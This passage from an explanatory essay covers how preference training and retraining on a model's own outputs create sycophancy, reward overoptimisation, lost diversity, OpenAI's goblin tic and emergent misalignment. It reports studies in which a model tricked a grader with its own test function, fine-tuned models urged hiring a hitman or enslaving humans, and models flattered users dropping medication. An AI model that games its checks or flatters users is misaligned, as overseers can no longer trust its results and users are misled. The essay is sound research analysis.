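A weak preference in the data can have a strong effect on the model. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more validating in 28.4% of pairs and less validating in 19.8%. If a reward model learned exactly this preference, a validating answer would score $\log(28.4/19.8)=0.36$ higher, other things being equal. If 20% of answers were validating before training, that share would rise under the KL optimum to 26% with $b=1$, 45% with $b=0.3$ and 90% with $b=0.1$. In practice, rewards for accuracy would counteract this, at least where the user is wrong.

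In the month of the ChatGPT incident, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Lambert describes it as tuned for the same voters, with long, emoji-filled and relentlessly enthusiastic answers. The released model later ranked far lower.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested two other possible sources of flattery. In the first experiment, they trained a small Llama model by RL with an AI judge. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judge's grading instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they suppressed those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, but randomly chosen values moved the score in both directions. Other researchers have found that training a model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic. In the second experiment, which involved no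 training, placing a description of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. This supports OpenAI's observation that ChatGPT's memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases.

### When a rising reward stops helping

Reward overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the measured reward after progress towards the true goal has started to reverse. It differs from overfitting because the measured reward can keep rising on new prompts too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied it using a reward model in place of human raters, whose labels would have been too expensive. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the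 results with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved as $d=\sqrt{D(p\,\|\,p_0)}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For RL, the gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each proxy. The slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the peak lies at $d^*=\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$ and has height $\beta d^*$. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the curve looks like this.

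| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

Stopping early loses little of the possible gain here. At $d=2$ the model has 96% of the maximum gain, with about half the KL divergence it takes to reach that maximum, whereas by $d=6$ it has lost more than half of the maximum gain. In these experiments too, a KL penalty did no better than stopping early.

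Best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, followed a different curve, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$. This curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

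Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy learns to give them higher scores, and it continues to do so after answers have become too long. The same could happen with supportiveness. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy equalled the true reward plus normally distributed noise, optimisation would waste some effort on the noise but would still raise the true reward. In their experiments, larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem.

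In this experiment, the gold model's choices are right by definition, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. People, however, may give a thumbs-up to an answer that doesn't serve them. Even a perfect model of ChatGPT users' ratings could therefore have rewarded flattery, and a bad mix of rewards could have done harm from the first training step. OpenAI published no curve of the two rewards during training, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o improved before getting worse or got worse from the start.

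Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgments are used as the gold reward. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula remains uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the decline can begin before a model finishes its first pass through the preference data.

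If developers split the same distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$, assuming the constants stay the same. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. The survey describes experiments that fit this qualitatively, in which retraining the reward model slowed overoptimisation but each round helped less than the one before.

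Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the analysis. They prove that, in a simplified model, the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The useful value of $K$ therefore grows only with the logarithm of $M$, so collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it by about 2.3.

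Aouad and colleagues used 600 to 300,000 comparisons in their experiments. Over that range $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by only 40%, and it predicted the peak reward well ($R^2=0.992$ in the main setting). Plain $\log M$ did almost as well at 0.990, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows the square root. The experiments tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers rather than model training.

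### Loss of diversity

Preference training can also make a model's answers too similar. Asked five times for a joke about coffee, a chatbot may say every time that the coffee filed a police report because it "got mugged". Researchers call this mode collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traces it to the preference stage. SFT preserved diversity, but DPO reduced it, and afterwards the model's answers to 40% to 79% of questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark all had the same meaning. Some of that agreement may be desirable, since many factual questions have one right answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT does not always preserve diversity and can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

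Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the loss to raters' taste for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward for an answer as its true quality plus a bonus for being likely under the base model:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+w\log p_0(y).$$

Substituting this into the KL optimum gives

$$p^*(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\,1+w/b}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{b}\right).$$

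The bonus raises the base model's probability ratio between two equally good answers to the power $1+w/b$. If $w=b$, a joke that was ten times as likely as an equally good one becomes a hundred times as likely. Training on such ratings therefore amplifies whatever was already most common, even when it is no better than the alternatives.

To estimate $w$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, and compared the raters' helpfulness scores with the answers' probabilities under two base models. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, clearly above zero. The strength of the collapse is less certain, because the estimates use log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With $b=0.1$, using 0.57 directly in the formula would turn a 2-to-1 ratio into 104 to 1, while first dividing it by 20, for a 20-token joke,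 would give 2.4 to 1.

Causes other than typicality bias are also possible. The small mathematics models in *Echo Chamber* converged on one format even though no person rated their answers. Replacing human raters with a model may not remove the bias either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that models acting as judges favour text they can easily predict, although fine-tuning hardly strengthens this preference.

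*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for, say, five answers with their probabilities, and the model then tends to give a range of answers instead of the most typical one. The researchers compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The average diversity scores across models, out of a maximum of 100%, were as follows.

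| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement, especially for jokes, came from asking for a list. Human raters saw the same pattern when they scored the dissimilarity of pairs of jokes on a four-point scale, giving 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems, raising the score from 2.07 to 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from probabilities on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly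 better with probabilities.

In one test, *Verbalized Sampling* recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Preference training had thus made many less typical answers rare, but a different prompt could still elicit them.

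## Goblins in ChatGPT, and models retrained on their own outputs

A year after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI traced another of ChatGPT's unwanted habits, putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors, to a reward. The reward applied only to one optional personality, but the habit also appeared outside that personality and persisted from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) partly attributes this to a feedback loop in which a model's outputs become training data and strengthen the habit. Controlled experiments suggest that reusing outputs as training data is rarely enough by itself to drive such a loop.

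### How OpenAI found the habit

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone, so the company was checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

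A word is not necessarily a tic just because a model uses it more often. Goblins may well be relevant when a user is planning a fantasy game, for example. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a tic as a recurrent expression that is only weakly related to what the conversation needs, and recommends comparing word frequencies with those in similar texts. OpenAI later classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

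The increase looked harmless until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one. This time OpenAI found mentions of the creatures were especially common among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. That option added system prompt instructions to act as a playful, enthusiastic mentor who avoids taking serious subjects too seriously. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

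Nerdy responses therefore contained about 27 times as many goblins as the average response. Compared with all other responses, the ratio was

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78.$$

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the prompt itself could have caused much of the concentration, since a request for playful language encourages whimsical metaphors even without special training. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask different questions.

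The November increase, which made "goblin" 2.75 times as common, is similarly ambiguous because it could have taken place entirely within the Nerdy personality. If that personality already produced two thirds of the mentions after the increase, all other responses together produced 0.92 times the earlier total.

### A reward for playfulness

To find a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had produced for the same task during RL, separating those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" from those that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

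Comparing answers to the same task rules out that goblins just appeared more often in tasks with higher scores, but it doesn't show whether the word itself or the style around it raised the score. An answer with a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing the goblin with a plainer metaphor and scoring the answer again would help distinguish the two, but OpenAI reports no such test.

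In either case RL would make goblins more common, because the selection equation depends only on how much more reward answers with the trait earn than answers without it. OpenAI reports the share of datasets in which this difference is positive but not how large it is, so the equation can't predict how fast goblins would spread. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because if the reward favours playfulness in general, removing one word from the data may let another tic develop.

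OpenAI does not explain why the model's playful metaphors included goblins to begin with. Commenters on the LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* pointed to older technical writing, in which engineers blamed mysterious faults on gremlins and a Unix manual described a gnome collecting the user's keystrokes. A model could easily have learned such metaphors in pretraining, though nobody has traced the source of the goblin metaphors.

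### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but it found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt over the course of training. This is OpenAI's main evidence that the habit transferred.

Two rates can grow by the same proportion but by very different amounts. Suppose goblins begin in 7.8% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of others, which matches the 78-fold ratio if each such answer contains one mention. Doubling both rates adds 7.8 percentage points to the first and 0.1 to the second, but leaves the ratio unchanged. Training that multiplies both rates by the same factor therefore cannot have created the 78-fold ratio, which probably came from the prompt or from an earlier stage of training.

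Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how a habit of mentioning goblins carries over from one prompt to another. They told Qwen3-4B to include a goblin in its answers to thousands of ordinary questions, then used the answers for SFT. During training they replaced the instruction with other system prompts, including the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They also tried training in two stages. The results below are averages over three personas, which are characters a prompt asks the model to adopt.

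| Goblin training | Goblins under the trained persona | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| First with no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a persona prompt alone hardly changed how often the model mentioned goblins under other prompts. When the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training raised goblin mentions under those other prompts by another 21.6 points.

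Zhao, Wu and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences all the others, so changes to it spread widely, while the effects of training on a distant persona stay local. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, habits stayed more local when the training prompt produced internal activations further from those of the default prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for a Llama model.

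For goblins, distance from the default explains only part of the result. The researchers trained the model to respond to web text under the Nerdy-style prompt as it would by default. This cut the distance by more than 90%, but the gap in goblin rates between that prompt and others shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points.

Goblins may have spread more easily in ChatGPT's answers if its default style already included some, as in the two-stage experiment. The comparison is limited because every SFT example contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's RL gave extra reward to answers that happened to contain one.

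### The proposed feedback loop

OpenAI suggests that later training then spread the habit further. The proposed loop has five steps, and the evidence for them varies.

| Step | Known or measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| RL rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to do this | |
| Some rewarded answers contain the tic | Answers with creature words scored higher in 76.2% of datasets | The words themselves raised the score |
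| The tic becomes more common in answers sampled during RL | Mentions rose with and without the Nerdy prompt | The Nerdy reward caused both increases |
| Sampled answers become SFT data | GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many goblins and gremlins | They came from answers that earlier RL had influenced |
| The next model produces the tic more readily | GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 | The recycled answers caused the increase |

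The loop can strengthen a habit without making it grow forever. Let $q_0$ be the rate of goblins in a model whose SFT data contains no recycled answers. Suppose RL multiplies the rate by $s$, and a share $f$ of the next model's SFT data comes from the current model after RL. If SFT reproduces the rate in its data, the next model starts RL at

$$q_{n+1}=(1-f)\,q_0+f\,s\,q_n.$$

When $fs$ is below 1, the starting rate settles at $(1-f)q_0/(1-fs)$. When $fs$ is above 1, the rate grows until goblins are no longer rare and the approximation fails. The table assumes RL triples the rate in each generation.

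| Generation | Rate after RL, no recycling | 20% recycled | 50% recycled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × q₀ | 3 × q₀ | 3 × q₀ |
| 2 | 3 × q₀ | 4.2 × q₀ | 6 × q₀ |
| 3 | 3 × q₀ | 4.9 × q₀ | 10.5 × q₀ |
| 4 | 3 × q₀ | 5.4 × q₀ | 17.3 × q₀ |
| Eventually | 3 × q₀ | 6 × q₀ | Continued growth |

If goblins are not rewarded, $s=1$ and the rate stays at $q_0$ however much of the data is recycled. In this model, recycling can pass a preference to the next generation and strengthen it, but it cannot create one. OpenAI has not published $f$ or $s$, so it is unclear whether the rate would have levelled off.

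### Why GPT-5.5 still needed an instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. Based on the usage figures alone, goblin mentions would fall by about 66% if Nerdy's users began to receive ordinary answers. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words.

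GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt, but weaker evidence for the loop, because the original reward may still have been active during part of GPT-5.5's training. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to train comparable models with only the reward or only the recycled data.

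Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions. The line, which Willison (2026) reproduced in full, bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. It became public in a file that OpenAI posted on GitHub, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. According to a report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), the line appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words.

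The new instruction covered Codex. In early May, while the TidBITS writer was preparing a presentation in ChatGPT, its replies mentioned a "spreadsheet goblin" and "little formatting goblins". The writer added a ban on such mentions to their ChatGPT custom instructions.

Such bans leave the trained tendency in place and may only partly suppress it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues showed this with a more serious behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B until it accepted every harmful request in their test. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced acceptance to 26.2%, whereas the original model had accepted none.

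Before OpenAI published its explanation, the LessWrong post had tried to reproduce the goblins in five GPT-5 models. When asked without a system prompt what they would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers. The post took this and similar tests as evidence that the goblins did not come from training on human feedback. But each model gave only ten answers, and a model that mentions no goblins in ten answers could still have a true rate of up to about 26%. Direct questions about fantasy are also a poor test for a habit that appears in answers about unrelated topics, such as spreadsheets.

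A developer could instead try to confine a habit to one system prompt during training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", with a KL penalty for changing the model's behaviour when it had no system prompt. The penalty reduced the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%.

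They tested a similar penalty in RL on programming problems with a grader that the model could trick by supplying its own test function. The model cheated in 49.8% of answers after ordinary RL and 0.2% with the penalty. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 45.4% after ordinary RL and to 44.2% with the penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs. A standard KL penalty under the training prompt also prevented cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

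In this RL test, the penalty prevented cheating even under the training prompt, possibly because the model never discovered the trick. That result is ideal when the goal is to prevent cheating, but it doesn't show whether the method could preserve a desired quirk in one personality during RL while keeping it out of the others.

### Retraining models without a reward

OpenAI's investigation had no control model trained without recycled answers. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) directly studied the effects of repeatedly training models on their own outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They studied seven traits in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment,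 which they taught through risky financial advice.

Each run began with a small set of examples that gave an initial model one of these traits. The resulting seed model then wrote the training data for the next model, which wrote data for the one after that. The researchers tried three kinds of training:

- In SFT, models learned from their predecessors' answers to questions about everyday dilemmas.
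- In synthetic document fine-tuning, they learned from free-form texts that their predecessors had written from neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition. This imitates the way AI-written web pages enter pretraining data.
- In DPO, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as though users always liked the newest version better.

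GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100 based on answers to 12 questions. A run counted as amplification if the score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or later. This threshold was meant to exceed the normal variation between runs.

| Training | Each cycle starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Initial model | Traits mostly persist or fade, with rare and fragile growth |
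| Synthetic documents | Initial model | Amplification in 12 of 270 runs |
| Synthetic documents | Previous model | No significant amplification |
| DPO | Initial model | Almost no amplification |
| DPO | Previous model | Reliable growth, though its size depends on the trait |

The SFT cases were extremely sensitive to the amount of data. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each later model trained on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets made traits more stable but did not amplify them. In one experiment, bliss persisted for 20 cycles.

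Roe and colleagues used new random seeds to repeat SFT runs that had amplified a trait. When they kept the seed model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again, 36 of them involving hopelessness. When they retrained the seed model too, only 1 of 170 did. The loop itself is less fragile than the 1-in-170 result suggests, because many retrained seed models never acquired the trait properly. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples was enough to raise the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40.

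Training on synthetic documents amplified bliss in 5 cases, pessimism about NVIDIA in 5 and misalignment in 2. In the clearest cases with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the behaviour grew when each cycle used 30 documents but not when it used 50.

By contrast, bliss and superstitious optimism rose over successive cycles of continual DPO, in which each cycle started from the previous model, and reached an extreme level in some runs. Contempt for humanity increased moderately and misalignment only slightly. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, and also when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier.

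### Why continual preference training compounds

A short calculation helps explain why the starting point matters so much in DPO. If preferred answers come from the latest model and rejected ones from the initial model, DPO learns to favour answers that the latest model is more likely to write. For the penalty coefficient $b$, its ideal solution is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p_{\text{start}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{latest}}(y)}{p_{\text{initial}}(y)}\right)^{1/b},$$

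where $p_{\text{start}}$ is the model from which the cycle starts. Let $G$ be the difference between the trait's log-odds in the latest model and in the initial one. A cycle that restarts from the initial model changes this gap from $G$ to $G/b$. A cycle that continues from the latest model changes it to $G(1+1/b)$.

Roe and colleagues used values of $b$ between 0.025 and 0.4, so the ideal solution would increase the gap whether training restarted or continued. In each later cycle, however, their main DPO runs made only one pass over at most 160 pairs and probably stopped far short of that solution. If we model this by replacing $1/b$ with a smaller effective strength $e$, restarting shrinks the gap whenever $e$ is below 1, but continuing increases it for any positive $e$.

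For example, suppose the initial model shows a trait in 5% of answers, the seed model shows it in 10%, and $e=0.5$.

| Cycles after the seed model | Restarting each time | Continuing each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 22% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 40% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 70% |

This roughly matches the experiments, in which scores under continual DPO began near the initial model's level and then climbed. But the simple model does not explain why restarted runs with a constant learning rate and a large dataset increased a trait at first, then stopped increasing it after the second cycle. It would predict either continued growth or decay.

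Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual post-training, but their results support a narrower conclusion, because continual training on documents did not amplify traits. Continuing from the previous model seems to matter mainly when training also favours that model's answers over earlier ones.

### What a reward adds to the loop

In OpenAI's loop, the Nerdy reward favoured answers with creature words. Most of these experiments had no such preference, because SFT and document training reproduce the previous model's outputs without favouring those that express the trait more strongly. Roe and colleagues did not test RL with a reward for the trait, so their mostly stable results do not contradict OpenAI's explanation.

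If anything, they make it more likely that selection was necessary. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found that language models trained on their predecessors' text lost rare forms before common ones over ten generations, each trained from the same base model. One reason is that developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which favours likely words. At 0.8, the study's default, a word with a 1% probability in a choice between two words appears only about 0.3% of the time. A goblin metaphor that wasn't rewarded would tend to disappear with repeated retraining of this kind.

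Choosing which outputs to retrain on can reverse this. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image model retrained on selected outputs produced more and more aeroplanes, the class the selection favoured most. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work in which this kind of selection acts as a hidden form of preference training. A company that retrains a model only on its highly rated answers could therefore spread a tic through SFT, even though SFT uses no reward.

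Earlier studies of preference training found the same effect with style. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) compared DPO on a fixed dataset with repeated rounds in which a reward model judged the latest model's answers. The first round, with 20,000 pairs, produced about as much formatting bias as fixed DPO with 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a similar loop for length, in which long answers win, the next model writes longer ones, and some of those win again. A correction for length reduced the average length difference between winning and losing answers from 1,031 characters to −21.

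OpenAI also measured something different from Roe and colleagues. An increase from 0.2% to 0.55% of answers is 175%, large enough for millions of users to notice, but would be far below a 15-point threshold on a trait score. Small recurring tics could therefore grow substantially in a loop that Roe and colleagues would classify as stable.

### Amplification and coherence

When traits did grow in the experiments, answers often became less coherent. One SFT run reached almost the maximum score for superstitious optimism with answers that were mostly repeated lucky emojis. Hopeless models fell into loops of apologies. Roe and colleagues see this incoherence as a natural deterrent, since nobody would want to deploy such a model or learn from its answers.

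A likely cause is that each model copies its predecessor's defects along with the trait. With only 30 or 40 answers in the training set, a few repetitive ones can have a large effect on the next model. The judge may also reward such answers, because one made entirely of lucky symbols expresses the trait very clearly.

Repetition also makes coherence harder to measure. The usual measure, perplexity, is low when a model can easily predict each next word, so a long string of repeated emojis can score well. The researchers therefore also measured perplexity on short blocks of text without the preceding context.

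Continual DPO largely avoided the trade-off. Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. The models' choice of next words at first became more varied as the trait grew, so the training was not simply making them repeat one answer. In the three runs where coherence fell sharply, this variety fell too.

Loss of coherence is a poor safeguard against traits that fit into otherwise normal text. In some SFT runs, sycophantic models remained fluent while praising users who planned to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils. A goblin metaphor affects an answer's coherence even less. OpenAI noted that no failing evaluation or sudden change in a training metric had pointed to the goblins.

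For continual DPO, Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds build on one another and restarting from the initial model between rounds. They also advise developers to track traits that people may rate highly despite their drawbacks, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

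## Insecure code and invented characters: why one trained behaviour brings out others

ChatGPT's goblin habit spread from one personality to other prompts, but the behaviour was still only mentioning goblins. Fine-tuning can also bring out behaviours that the training examples never contained. In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then sometimes answered ordinary questions unrelated to code by recommending hiring a hitman or declaring that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They first reported it in a February 2025 preprint and later published it in *Nature*.

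The leading explanation is that a pretrained model can already simulate many characters, or personas, whose traits tend to go together. Training that strengthens one trait may strengthen a whole character.

### Insecure code and its controls

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for programming help, each with a response that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. In one example, a function for copying a file also lets every user of the computer change the copy. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks.

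Betley and colleagues then asked the trained model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers left out incoherent ones. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers had selected these questions, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in everyday use.

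The rate rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. But other training data had a strong effect on smaller models too. Betley and colleagues describe work by other researchers who trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports. Misalignment reached 40% in some of these models, and the smallest model tested had 0.5 billion parameters.

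Three control experiments narrowed down the cause.

| Training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | 20% |
| Secure code | No comparable effect |
| Compliance with harmful requests | No comparable effect |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, for example to teach with | No comparable effect |

The last control used the same insecure code as the main experiment and changed only the request. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the code, not just the code itself, causes the effect. The control with harmful requests shows that emergent misalignment is more than a loss of safety training. Models trained to comply with such requests did so without showing the general malice, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

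The effect does not require safety training either, since a Qwen base model also gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code. This result is less clear-cut, because the base model answered everything with code and the researchers had to place their questions inside a web-programming task. One answer was a line of code that would display "join my cult", which counts as both insecure code and misaligned.

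Betley and colleagues also checked whether stopping training early would avoid broad misalignment. In the fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model, the insecure-code runs began to show more misalignment than the secure-code runs after about 40 steps. The two sets of runs had diverged in coding behaviour earlier, but that behaviour was still developing. Stopping before the misalignment appeared would therefore have left the coding task only partly learned.

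### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with many other kinds of training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

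RL had this effect too. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions. Since a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a full example answer, they take this result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, although safety training had made little difference in the SFT experiments. This would make sense if the starting model matters more in RL, which reinforces the model's own samples.

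To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many separate directions, called features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. They built theirs from activations on pretraining text, then searched its 2.1 million features in three steps:

1. They found the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after training on wrong answers.
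2. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o's activations and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned answers.
3. They looked at the texts that activated those ten most.

The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also increased more in every misaligned model in the main comparison than in any aligned one. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

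The researchers selected these ten features from 2.1 million because they can cause misalignment, so that effect is unsurprising. The better evidence is that the features also activate on villains and sarcastic speakers in ordinary text, which played no part in the selection. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns various personas in pretraining, and that training on wrong answers amplifies the misaligned ones because they make such answers more likely. This also brings out those personas' other traits. Some of the o3-mini models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

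However, the toxic persona feature is only part of the explanation. Strengthening it produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, and none of the ten features reproduced a fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method that starts from a named trait instead of searching for changes. Given a trait such as "evil" and a short description, software writes prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of prompts. Adding the vector to the model's activations makes the model show the trait, which confirms that the vector affects behaviour rather than merely correlating with it.

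The researchers studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training on incorrect solutions to mathematics problems increased all three. The vectors also gave a good indication, before training, of which datasets would do this. In real conversations, the vectors helped identify examples that a language model judge had missed, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector.

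### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, combine these findings into a general account of AI assistants. They use "the Assistant" for the character whose lines a language model writes in a chat. *The Persona Selection Model* has four premises:

1. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, including different possibilities for what the Assistant is like.
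2. Fine-tuning updates this distribution. Each training example counts as evidence for the characters who would have responded that way and against those who would not.
3. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt and chance continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the AI system behaves.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, because to continue a story, a base model has to keep track of what its characters want. For the second, Marks and colleagues cite a model that other researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It began to answer unrelated questions as though it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. The findings on persona features also support the second premise, although Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding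 features that survive from pretraining than at finding new ones.

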